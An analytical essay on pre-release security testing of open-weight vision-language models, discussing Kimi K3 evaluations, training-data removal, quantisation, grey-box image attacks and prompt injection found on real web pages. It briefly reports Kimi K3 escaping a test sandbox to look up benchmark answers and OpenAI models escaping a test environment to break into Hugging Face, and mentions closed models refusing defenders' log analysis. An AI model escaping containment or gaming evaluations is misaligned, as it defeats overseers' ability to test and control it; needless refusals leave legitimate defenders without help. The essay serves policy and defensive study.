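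Release means making a model available to others, as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. Deployment means using a model in a particular system with real users. An insurer that connects a model to its claims system is deploying it, even if another company released the model two years earlier.

With a hosted-only model, the developer controls both release and deployment, since a repair or withdrawal reaches every product that other firms have built on its API. With open weights, the developer decides once to release the model, and anyone who downloads it can then decide whether to deploy it. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control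 who has access and withdraw the model.

AISI also considers this permanence a benefit of open models, because it gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. For example, a hospital that has spent months checking a model on its own scans does not want the developer to change it suddenly.

Some releases are harder to reverse than others. Few people have the hardware for Moonshot's largest models, so if Moonshot and the main hosting companies all withdrew one, most users would lose it, though a well-funded attacker would not. Withdrawing the much smaller Molmo 3 would achieve very little. TechInformed reports that the licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, while a company using K3 internally needs none. The licence therefore gives Moonshot some leverage over large hosts but almost none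 over private copies.

### When a finding can still change something

| Moment of review | Who can test | What a finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outside access | The developer and evaluators it invites | The training data, the weights, and whether to release the model at all |
| Between hosted launch and publication of the weights | Anyone with access to the hosted service, as well as the developer | The weights and the date or decision to publish them; filters on the hosted service |
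| Before each deployment | The deployer and its hosting company | That system: the choice of model, its filters, and what an answer can trigger |
| After each modification | The modifier | The modified version, and whether to pass it on |

When to review a model depends on the risk. Evaluators have to measure hacking ability before the weights are released, because criminals who download the model won't have their copies reviewed. The damage from visual prompt injection depends on what the model's answers can trigger, which only the deployer knows, so the deployer has to assess that risk before putting the model into use.

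It is also hard to say when a change creates a new deployment. The insurer may edit the model's standing instructions every week, and a full review each time would be unworkable. It is more sensible to require one when the insurer changes what the model can receive or what its answers can do. For example, letting the model approve small claims without a human should count as a new deployment, even if the weights and instructions stay the same.

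Some questions cannot be answered until an organisation is preparing to deploy the model. According to TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that, before connecting an AI agent to real data or infrastructure, organisations decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. A developer cannot decide this for a customer it has never met. But deployers may have little information from the developer. In its listing for K3, NVIDIA tells them to test repeatedly before deployment, and lists the details of the testing already done as "Undisclosed".

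### Kimi K3: eleven days from launch to download

Moonshot launched K3 through its apps and API on 16 July 2026. In the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, it promised to release the weights by 27 July and said it would use the time to align technical details with hosting partners and open-source maintainers so that the rollout would be reliable. It did not present the delay as a security review.

Outsiders used it for one anyway, and on 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment. The timing was unusual for an open-weight model. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its release in November 2025. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July, after its release in June.

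UK AISI / CAISI (2026) examined K3's hacking ability with two tests. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the published results with the American models' ExploitBench average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

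| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws on which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of K3's success rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. But the one success proves that K3 can complete the attack, and the two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result doesn't show how K3 would fare against a well-run security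 team.

The institutes ran only some of their tests because of the "specifics" of K3's hosting setup, which they do not explain. AISI's earlier work may help explain the choice. It had tested previous open-weight models without using the developers' own servers, and it planned to do the same with K3 once the weights were public. An evaluator also has good reason not to run private tests through the servers of the company it is examining. Testing K3 without those servers was not possible before 27 July, so the fuller examination had to wait until it could no longer affect the release. With only some of the tests run, K3's overall score for hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

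K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capabilities, so the table compares ability, not how well each company prevents misuse. Moonshot could have added filters to its own service after reading the assessment, but the released weights would not have included them.

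K3 reads images, and Moonshot advertised its "native vision capabilities", but the institutes mention no test with image input. As the institutes describe them, neither writing code to exploit V8 nor working through the simulated network requires images. They did not examine whether an altered photo would mislead K3, whether a picture of a request would get past its refusals, or whether text in a screenshot could redirect it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate outside evaluation, also tested hacking. It found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but recorded no verified solve on its harder set of tasks.

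There is no sign that the joint assessment changed the release. Moonshot published the weights late on 27 July, as 北京日报's *月之暗面正式开源Kimi K3，人人都可下载部署* (2026) reported, and kept to its schedule. In its announcement, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried as *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot invites everyone to download and deploy the model but does not mention the assessment. It may still have considered the findings. The institutes made no recommendation about the release, and Moonshot could have found reassurance in the gap between K3 and the American models. Four days was enough time to postpone publication but hardly enough to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

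There were more findings after the weights were released. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, a finding could influence the next model and warn people about this one, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

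### Changing the model before anyone has it

Moonshot did act before release with the next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

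Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts at writing a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3 per cent, as Constantin notes, which means Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than K3.

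The cuts did not make K3.1 Pro harmless, but on Moonshot's figures they met the company's stated aim. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting to avoid weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, at 85.7 per cent, and remained behind the best closed models.

A clear advantage of removing training data over using filters and refusals is that the effect stays in the weights. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro cannot simply switch the missing skill back on, though they may be able to restore it by retraining the model with suitable data and a great deal of computing power. Developers have to remove the data early. Once the hosted version was running in October, Moonshot could still have postponed releasing the weights, but rebuilding the training data would have meant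 repeating much of the work.

### An encoder older than the product

OpenAI published the image encoder CLIP in 2021. Two years later, LLaVA, one of the first widely used open vision-language models, included CLIP as a component, and others have since built products on LLaVA. "Before deployment" could refer to any of these steps, so the phrase doesn't settle when someone should have reviewed CLIP.

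A reviewer in 2021 could have tested whether altered images produced misleading vectors. Zhao and colleagues later used CLIP to build such images. But CLIP does not write answers, so it has no refusals to bypass and cannot follow instructions hidden in a picture. Those weaknesses appear only when someone connects the encoder to a language model. Reviewing an encoder before its release is worthwhile, but the review can cover only misread images, and a later developer who calls the encoder "tested" should say what it was tested for.

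Moonshot trained K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, from scratch, whereas K2.5's encoder descended from SigLIP. In the announcement that 华尔街见闻 carried, Moonshot says the new encoder performs as well as one that starts from SigLIP. K3 therefore cannot directly inherit a flaw specific to SigLIP's parameters, though its encoder could still make similar mistakes.

AI4Industry copied MoonViT-V2 out of K3's files and published it as *MoonViT V2*, without the connector or the language model. Another user, Drifter4242, had already published K2.5's encoder with its connector as *Kimi-K2.5 Vision Weights*. Those files total about 900 megabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. A developer who builds on one of these encoders can truthfully say that it comes from a well-known model, and one who uses K3's encoder can add that two governments assessed K3. But those assessments covered hacking ability and don't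 show how the encoder handles an altered photo.

Model components with the same name may not have the same origin. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL*, the page for a model from 2025, calls its encoder MoonViT, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* lists a MoonViT with 400 million parameters in a model from 2026. The two encoders may or may not have the same parameters, so anyone who wants to rely on a test of the earlier one has to compare the files.

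### A compressed copy

People who modify a model often compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They round each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible values for each parameter from 65,536 to 16 and cuts the files to about a quarter of their size.

The rounding changes nearly every parameter slightly. Most answers stay the same, but a close decision can change. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal score for refusing, r, exceeds its score for complying, c. A rounding error of 0.5 can't change the decision when r − c = 5, but it may when r − c = 0.3. Few ordinary requests are that close, so a standard accuracy test would barely show the difference, but attackers look for the requests that are.

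Who compresses a model, and when, also affects whether the developer's tests cover the compressed version. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot trained K3 with weights rounded to 4 bits from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so a test of the official version is a test of the compressed one. When an outsider rounds a finished 16-bit model, the result is a version its developer never tested.

Repeating the entire review for every compressed copy would be excessive. Whoever compresses the model could instead run the same harmful requests and attacks on the original and the copy, then compare the answers one by one. Comparing averages would not be enough, because if ten of 500 requests switch from refusal to compliance and ten others switch the opposite way, the average stays the same even though attackers have gained ten requests that work.

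### A company's retrained variant

Retraining alters a model far more than rounding does, and companies routinely retrain public models for their own work. They might hope that a private variant is safe from attacks built on the public model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong, tested this in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. In their "grey-box" threat model, the attacker has the base model's weights but doesn't know the variant's parameters or how it was trained, and cannot query it while building the attack. The base models were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

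Without mounting any attack, the researchers retrained only the language model of the larger version on 205,000 general examples intended to make its answers more helpful. The model failed to refuse two of 520 harmful requests (0.38 per cent) before retraining and 236 (45.38 per cent) afterwards. A company could cause the same change by accident, and Alibaba's own tests of the original model would not reveal it.

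In a harder test for the attacker, the researchers retrained the models on about 3,900 examples designed to improve safety. They compared an ordinary image attack with one built to tolerate changes in the image encoder, which they combined with a typed instruction. These are the success rates for the larger model:

| Parts retrained | Ordinary image attack | Grey-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the public base model) | 98.8% | 99.7% |
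| Language model | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and image encoder | 0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 0% | 86.5% |

A company that retrained the whole model and tested it with the ordinary attack would have recorded a success rate of zero. It might reasonably have concluded that its variant was secure, even though a better attack from the same public starting point succeeded more than 86 per cent of the time. On the smaller model, the grey-box attack's success rate never fell below 96 per cent.

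These rates probably overstate the harm. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained a set compliant phrase, which the attack was designed to produce, and no wording typical of a refusal. They did not check whether the rest of the answer would help a criminal. Success also depended partly on the typed instruction. On the fully retrained larger model, the success rate fell to 17.7 per cent without the instruction, and was 1.9 per cent with the instruction alone.

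A separate experiment used the image without that instruction and measured how often the same model continued a text in a toxic way. The share of toxic continuations rose from 15.1 per cent with no attack to 58.2 per cent with the grey-box image, but fell to 8.2 per cent with the ordinary attack image. The grey-box image therefore exploited a weakness that the descendant had inherited from its parent. However, the attackers could change the image's pixels without limit, so a person who saw it might well notice that something was wrong.

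This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks transfer between closely related models but rarely to others. The grey-box images worked poorly on GPT-4o and even on Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation from the same company. Companies may also retrain on millions of examples, many more than the researchers used, so their models could end up further from the parent.

Alibaba could have looked for such weaknesses before it published Qwen2-VL, but it could not have tested variants that did not yet exist. Only the modifier can test the private variant before customers use it. Whatever the law requires of modifiers, a useful test would include attacks developed on the base model and designed to survive retraining. It would also measure how often the variant refuses harmful requests when nobody is attacking it.

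## The argument for testing before release, and the objections to it

The concerns that led Zhao and colleagues to call for security tests in 2023 are a reason to test open models at some point. Testing before release, while a finding can still reach every copy, needs a longer argument with five premises:

1. Ordinary benchmarks do not reveal how badly a model behaves when someone attacks it.
2. Developers can fix some flaws, or limit their harm, only before the weights are out.
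3. The organisations that deploy a model often cannot or will not test it themselves.
4. The harm at stake, beyond what attackers can already do by other means, is large enough to justify the cost and delay.
5. Someone will act on the findings.

If all five hold, testers should attack open vision-language models before developers release them.

The premises multiply rather than add up. Let p be the chance that a review finds something important that nobody knew, q the chance that someone then acts on it effectively, and H the harm this prevents that no later test would have prevented anyway. A review that costs C is worthwhile if

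p × q × H > C

The first premise concerns p, the second and fifth concern q, and the third and fourth concern H and C. With the invented figures p = 0.3, q = 0.5 and H = $2 million, a review is worth $300,000. If q falls to 0.02 because the developer ignores unfavorable findings, the review is worth $12,000. An objection can therefore defeat the argument by showing that a single factor is close to zero.

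The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this into a public dispute. In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". He was partly answering an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and had been signed by more than 270 organisations by 3 August. NVIDIA also launched an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Axios points out that these positions tend to match business interests, since NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic earns its money from closed models that only it can supply.

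The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. The letter supports red-teaming, and Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree about whether testing must come before release and whether governments should require it. Neither document mentions images, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to vision-language models.

### Benchmarks and the worst case

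Few people would dispute the first premise, since an insurer cannot tell from Kimi K2.5's score on university-level picture questions how the model will read a photo that a fraudster has altered. A more serious objection is that the insurer would also learn little from a security test if every model fails it. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to an image can fool a computer, and Zhao and colleagues themselves describe this weakness as well known.

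Models vary widely in how vulnerable they are to image attacks. In the OpenRT comparison, a plain picture of a harmful request rarely worked on GPT-5.2 but often worked on Llama 4 Maverick. A buyer who knew only that image attacks exist could not have guessed this difference, and a developer who saw the Llama result before release would have a specific problem to work on.

Basic tests can also take little computing time. Zhao and colleagues needed between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 graphics card to build each altered image against a surrogate model, so a thousand test images would take about a quarter of an hour. Their query stage was slower, with roughly 800 questions to the target model per image, but a developer can skip it because they have the model's weights. Running the target model and judging its answers adds time, but far less than training the model takes.

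The objection does hold for a lazy review. If a tester runs one old attack, records that the model is vulnerable and stops, p is close to zero. A useful review compares the model with its predecessors and competitors, and focuses on what is new, such as a retrained encoder or the ability to operate a computer.

### The case for openness

Publishing a model's weights is itself a way to get it tested, which is the most serious challenge to the second premise. The industry letter argues that a broad community can examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote when he shared the letter that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

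In their 2023 study, for example, Zhao and colleagues attacked only open models so that others could reproduce the results. If the developers had kept those models private until somebody approved them, the study, which called for testing, might never have happened.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the benefits of openness. Its 25 authors include staff at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish and host open models. They argue that researchers need lasting access to a fixed model to reproduce results, and that developers of closed models undermine this access by retiring old versions. Safety filters on closed models can also prevent legitimate research, such as studies that need a model to imitate abusive speech. Companies with confidential data can run an open model without sending that data to anyone. And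 because many people can modify an open model, no single company decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for everyone.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect customised models to differ more from one another, so that one flaw would be less likely to break every product at once. For image attacks, this benefit is smaller than it sounds, because variants of one parent model can seem different in use and still share a weakness, as the grey-box attack on retrained Qwen2-VL models showed.

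An incident in July 2026 showed why defenders may need open models. According to Axios, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial models, the models refused because the material looked dangerous, so the staff used open models on their own machines.

These are good reasons to release models, but they do not show that testing should wait until after release. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find a flaw, somebody repairs it and users install the update. Updating a model is harder. The repaired model is a new set of weights that may answer unrelated questions differently, and a firm that retrained the old version has to repeat its work on the new one. Even the letter describes modified versions as "difficult to trace or reverse".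 Attackers also receive the weights on the same day as well-intentioned testers.

We don't yet know whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. It gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders need models as strong as the attackers'. Both examples could be right, but neither is much evidence about images.

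A developer can also have a model tested early and still release it openly. Thinking Machines, an American AI company in NVIDIA's alliance, published the weights of Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and audio, which let the public examine it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it gave four outside organisations early access to the model, ran its own tests of harmful requests across 17 languages and all three kinds of input, and retrained the model to see how dangerous a determined user could make it.

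A review may, however, find a flaw that nobody knows how to repair. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, acknowledges in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injected instructions are not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". A developer can still respond in other ways. It can release the model without a risky feature, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-4's image input over safety concerns. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by removing training data. A developer can also warn deployers not to let the model approve payments.

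The second premise therefore supports early testing most strongly for hacking ability, which a developer can reduce before release but cannot take back afterwards. The case is weaker for attacks that use invisible changes to images, because finding the flaw early may lead only to a warning. A warning issued after release would still be useful, but some firms would already have built their products.

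### Testing the product instead

Another objection is that testing is necessary but should come later, when the model is used in a product. A misread photo might do no harm in one product and cost thousands in another. On this view, an insurer that uses the model in its claims system should test that system, and the developer should not spend money guessing what the insurer might build.

A right to test does not mean that anyone will, even though the insurer knows its own system best. Microsoft, which hosts the letter that promises safety through many testers, also hosts models it does not sell directly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article in which a former State Department official argues for testing Chinese models, quotes Microsoft's documentation on these models. They "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer. According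 to the article, Microsoft's original announcement about DeepSeek-R1 is the only case in which a major cloud provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model.

Providers may have run tests without publicising them. But if the customer and the host each rely on the other to test the model, the customer has no protection. Kapoor and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2024. They write that people usually expect the maker of a closed model to answer for its safety, but there are no settled norms for dividing that responsibility when the model is open. They recommend that developers say which safety work they have done and which they are leaving to others.

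Testing before release also reduces duplicated effort. Suppose 1,000 firms build on the same model and a decent test of its image handling costs $20,000. If each firm pays for its own test, together they spend $20 million, mostly to learn the same thing. A single test before release would cost $200,000 even at ten times the price. The firms would still have to test their own products, but they could start from a known set of weaknesses. Small firms without security staff would benefit most.

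Product testing is necessary after a model's release, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model beforehand. Because product makers also test, the model's developer doesn't have to cover every use. It makes sense for the developer to test what the model is advertised to do, such as reading documents or operating a computer, and to leave unusual uses to whoever invents them.

### Marginal risk

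The fourth premise asks whether the harm is large enough. A common mistake is to count every harm a model could contribute to, including harm that would happen without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose looking at marginal risk instead, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what closed models or existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If fraudsters carry out 1,000 scams of a certain kind each year and would carry out 1,050 with the new model, the model's marginal effect is 50 scams a year. This effect depends on the baseline. A model may add a lot compared with only web search and Photoshop, less compared with closed chatbots, and almost nothing if a similar open model is already available.

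Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The assessor names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, considers how easily society could adapt its defences, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that the studies may still be right, but on their own the studies do not show that open models make society less safe.

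They also judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because someone with little skill could use an open image generator that others had adapted to depict a particular person, and victims had already suffered harm. Those generators produce pictures, so they are not vision-language models in the sense used here, but the comparison shows that the risk added by openness can vary widely from one harm to another.

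The low rating for cybersecurity dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically. By 2026 those assumptions looked doubtful. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Mythos was closed, but open models follow closed ones within months, and in July K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. Any argument that still relies on the 2024 rating needs a new assessment with current models.

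The framework has two limits that its authors acknowledge. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should release a model, and it covers only risks that people have already thought of. It is also harder to apply to vision-language models, because it deals mainly with people who misuse a model, whereas in an injection the user is the victim.

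That difference affects the choice of baseline. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. That is the right question for misuse, because a criminal can choose any model, and a new one adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available. In an injection, however, the victim's employer or software supplier has chosen the model, and the existence of other vulnerable models does not protect the victim. For injections and misreadings, the better baseline is whatever the user would have used instead.

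### One model, two jobs

Suppose a developer publishes a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. One company uses it to caption holiday photographs in a private album. Another lets it control a computer by reading screenshots and clicking buttons, with access to the user's email and shopping accounts. Both companies use the same weights, so the model has the same weakness to hostile images in each job. The table applies the six steps to both.

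| Step | Captioning holiday photographs | Controlling a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A prankster shares a photo that produces a false or rude caption | A website owner or advertiser shows the model an image that makes it send money or files |
| Risk without the model | People already write wrong and rude captions | Fake sites already deceive people; hidden text already deceives some agents |
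| Existing defences | The album's owner sees the photo beside the caption and can correct it | Fraud checks and passwords, which help less when the agent is already logged in as the user |
| Evidence of added risk | None to speak of | Successful laboratory attacks; real losses reported from text, but not from images |
| Ease of new defences | Very easy: delete the caption | Moderate: require approval for payments, restrict accounts and sites, at some cost in convenience |
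| Assumptions | Nobody relies on the caption for anything important | Agents become common, and attackers find images worth the effort |

A rough calculation makes the difference clearer. Imagine that each product handles a million images, that one in 1,000 is hostile, and that 20 per cent of hostile images work:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 200 successful attacks

Two hundred successful attacks would give the album 200 silly captions, but on the computer agent they would lose $100,000 if each cost $500. Requiring approval for payments might prevent most of that loss without changing the model. Supporters of product testing have this kind of fix in mind. A test before release would have shown the second company that it needed the approval step.

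Small changes can make the harmless case riskier. If a blind user relies on the captions to identify medicine in a photo, a false caption may be dangerous, and the user cannot check it by looking. If the album company later lets the model order prints, its case partly resembles the one in the second column.

Publishing the weights doesn't noticeably increase the album's risk. For the computer agent, the added risk depends on the attack. Publication hardly helps an advertiser who prints a readable instruction on a banner, since that can be done without seeing the weights. It may help more with an invisible change to the image. Image jailbreaks built on one model usually fail on others, and if hidden instructions behave the same way, an attacker needs either many queries to the target or its weights, which publication supplies.

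A review of this model should therefore include attacks on computer control, but a quick check of the captions could be enough. A model that can only write captions needs little more than an automated test.

### Attacks in actual use

There appear to be no publicly documented cases of someone harming a real user by attacking a vision-language model through an image. PetaPixel's *Seemingly Harmless Photos Could Be Used to Hack AI Agents* (2025) described an experiment in which a doctored picture could make an AI agent that controls a computer repost the picture and give away passwords. The researchers knew of no such attack outside controlled experiments as of September 2025. They considered open-source systems the most exposed, because attackers can study how these systems interpret a photo.

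The reports from 2026 concern instructions to AI systems placed on web pages. In April, Google searched for such instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the search found harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A few pages contained instructions for an AI system to send private data to the page's author. But the Google researchers, quoted in *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), saw little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and inferred that attackers had not yet used them at scale.

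By July, there were reports of financial losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) describes two active campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden instructions on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments and trust fake sites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common such instructions are on real pages, because earlier research had mostly shown them in controlled settings.

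Sceptics can reasonably conclude that attackers prefer simpler methods. Hidden text is easy to produce and already works, so few criminals have a reason to calculate invisible changes to pixels. A review that spent its whole budget on such changes would be testing for the less likely attack.

However, image attacks could be happening without being recorded. Google's scan covered the code and plain text of web pages, so it would have missed an instruction that appears only inside a picture. It also left out social media, where people share a great many pictures. Someone who jailbreaks a private copy of a model leaves no public record, and a user whose agent books the wrong hotel may blame the agent rather than suspect an attack. The lack of known attacks makes it unlikely that they are causing widespread, obvious losses, but it is weak evidence against rarer ones.

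The simplest attack may also depend on the product. Text hidden in a page's code reaches an agent that reads the code, but not one that sees only screenshots. An attacker has to influence the second kind through the image, and readable words are the obvious choice. Testers should therefore try ordinary text in images before invisible changes. The losses from text injections and the spread of agents that use screenshots are both reasons to test computer control now, although neither shows that image attacks are already common.

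### Delay, small developers and foreign rivals

A review could delay a model's release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a presidential order of 2 June 2026 encouraged American AI companies to share models with the government a month before release. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months on average, so an extra month would lengthen the gap by a quarter. But Moonshot already published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro more than a week after launching each model, and a review short enough to fit into such an interval would add no delay.

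The cost of a review is a greater problem for small developers. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. A $200,000 review would add just over 3 per cent to that. For a university group that retrains a public model for $5,000, the same review would cost 40 times as much as the training, and the group would probably not publish the model.

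David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, makes the political version of this objection. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his warning that a licensing agency like the DMV, which issues American driving licences, would make models wait in long queues for approval. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic's proposals often exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn mostly agrees with Amodei, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, though large chains probably comply more easily.

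Exempting models by size suits some risks better than others. Small models are usually worse at hacking, so it makes sense to excuse them from a hacking test. But an 8-billion-parameter model can be very easy to hijack, and its small size won't protect users if it controls a popular browser. It would be fairer to have every developer run a cheap automated test of image handling, and to reserve expensive outside reviews for models that are highly capable or that developers promote for operating computers.

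Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, objects that Anthropic is advocating "what amounts to a ban" on open models. Whether that is fair depends on the standard models must meet. Most open models could pass if developers had to run tests and publish the results, but almost none could if refusals had to survive any later retraining, and that rule would work as a ban. Anthropic denies wanting a ban and says testing should determine whether open models carry extra risk. But in an essay that June, Amodei proposed that the authorities should have the release of unsafe frontier models "blocked or reversed", though only blocking would be possible for open models.

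Another objection, made by Sacks, is that China will not adopt the same constraints, and many of the best open models are Chinese. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues against banning open models, because less safe Chinese models would spread around the world if American developers withdrew. Hedlin wants the government to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in China's interest. The voluntary American scheme for reviews before release excludes open models, and some experts in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* expect this to help Chinese developers.

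Foreign competition weakens the case for delaying a model's release because of what criminals might do with it. If an equally capable foreign model is free to download, criminals can use that instead, and the delay achieves little. Competition does not weaken the case for checking whether a model can be turned against its own users. An American hospital whose agent runs on an American model is no safer because a Chinese model has the same flaw, and a developer that can prove its model resists such attacks can use that to attract customers. The objection based on foreign competition is therefore strongest against long, compulsory reviews of hacking ability in one country, and weak against a few days of testing whether images can turn a model against its users.

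### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The fifth premise has the least support. According to an article in Just Security, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but officials hesitated and left the results unpublished for months, so no one outside could act on them during that time. The release of K3 showed that even a timely report doesn't guarantee a response.

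Developers can act on review findings when they want to, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Thinking Machines also based its decision to release Inkling on its test results. Both companies had chosen to carry out these reviews and had decided which risks to examine. It is harder to find a case in which an outsider's finding about images delayed or changed the release of an open model.

Hosting companies and deployers can respond if the developer does not, so the premise does not depend entirely on the developer's goodwill. However, the responses that reach every copy do depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that identifying who should act does not by itself create the necessary coordination.

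A developer is more likely to act on test results if it decides before the test which ones would change its plans. For a model that controls a computer, it might commit to postponing release if hidden text in a screenshot triggers an unauthorised payment in more than a stated share of trials. Deciding afterwards is harder, because the launch date is public by then and the developer can make almost any result look acceptable.

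## Why a review is hard to carry out and hard to rely on

A developer may promise to postpone its release if an attack works in more than 1 per cent of trials. To apply that rule, it needs enough trials to measure so small a rate, a reliable way to tell success from failure, the hardware to run the model, and a model that behaves in the test as it will in use. Reviewers often lack at least one of these, and in Britain some tests could break the criminal law.

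### Zero successes and what they rule out

Suppose testers attack a model 300 times and every attack fails. If each attack has the same chance p of working and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that would still produce this result one time in 20 comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

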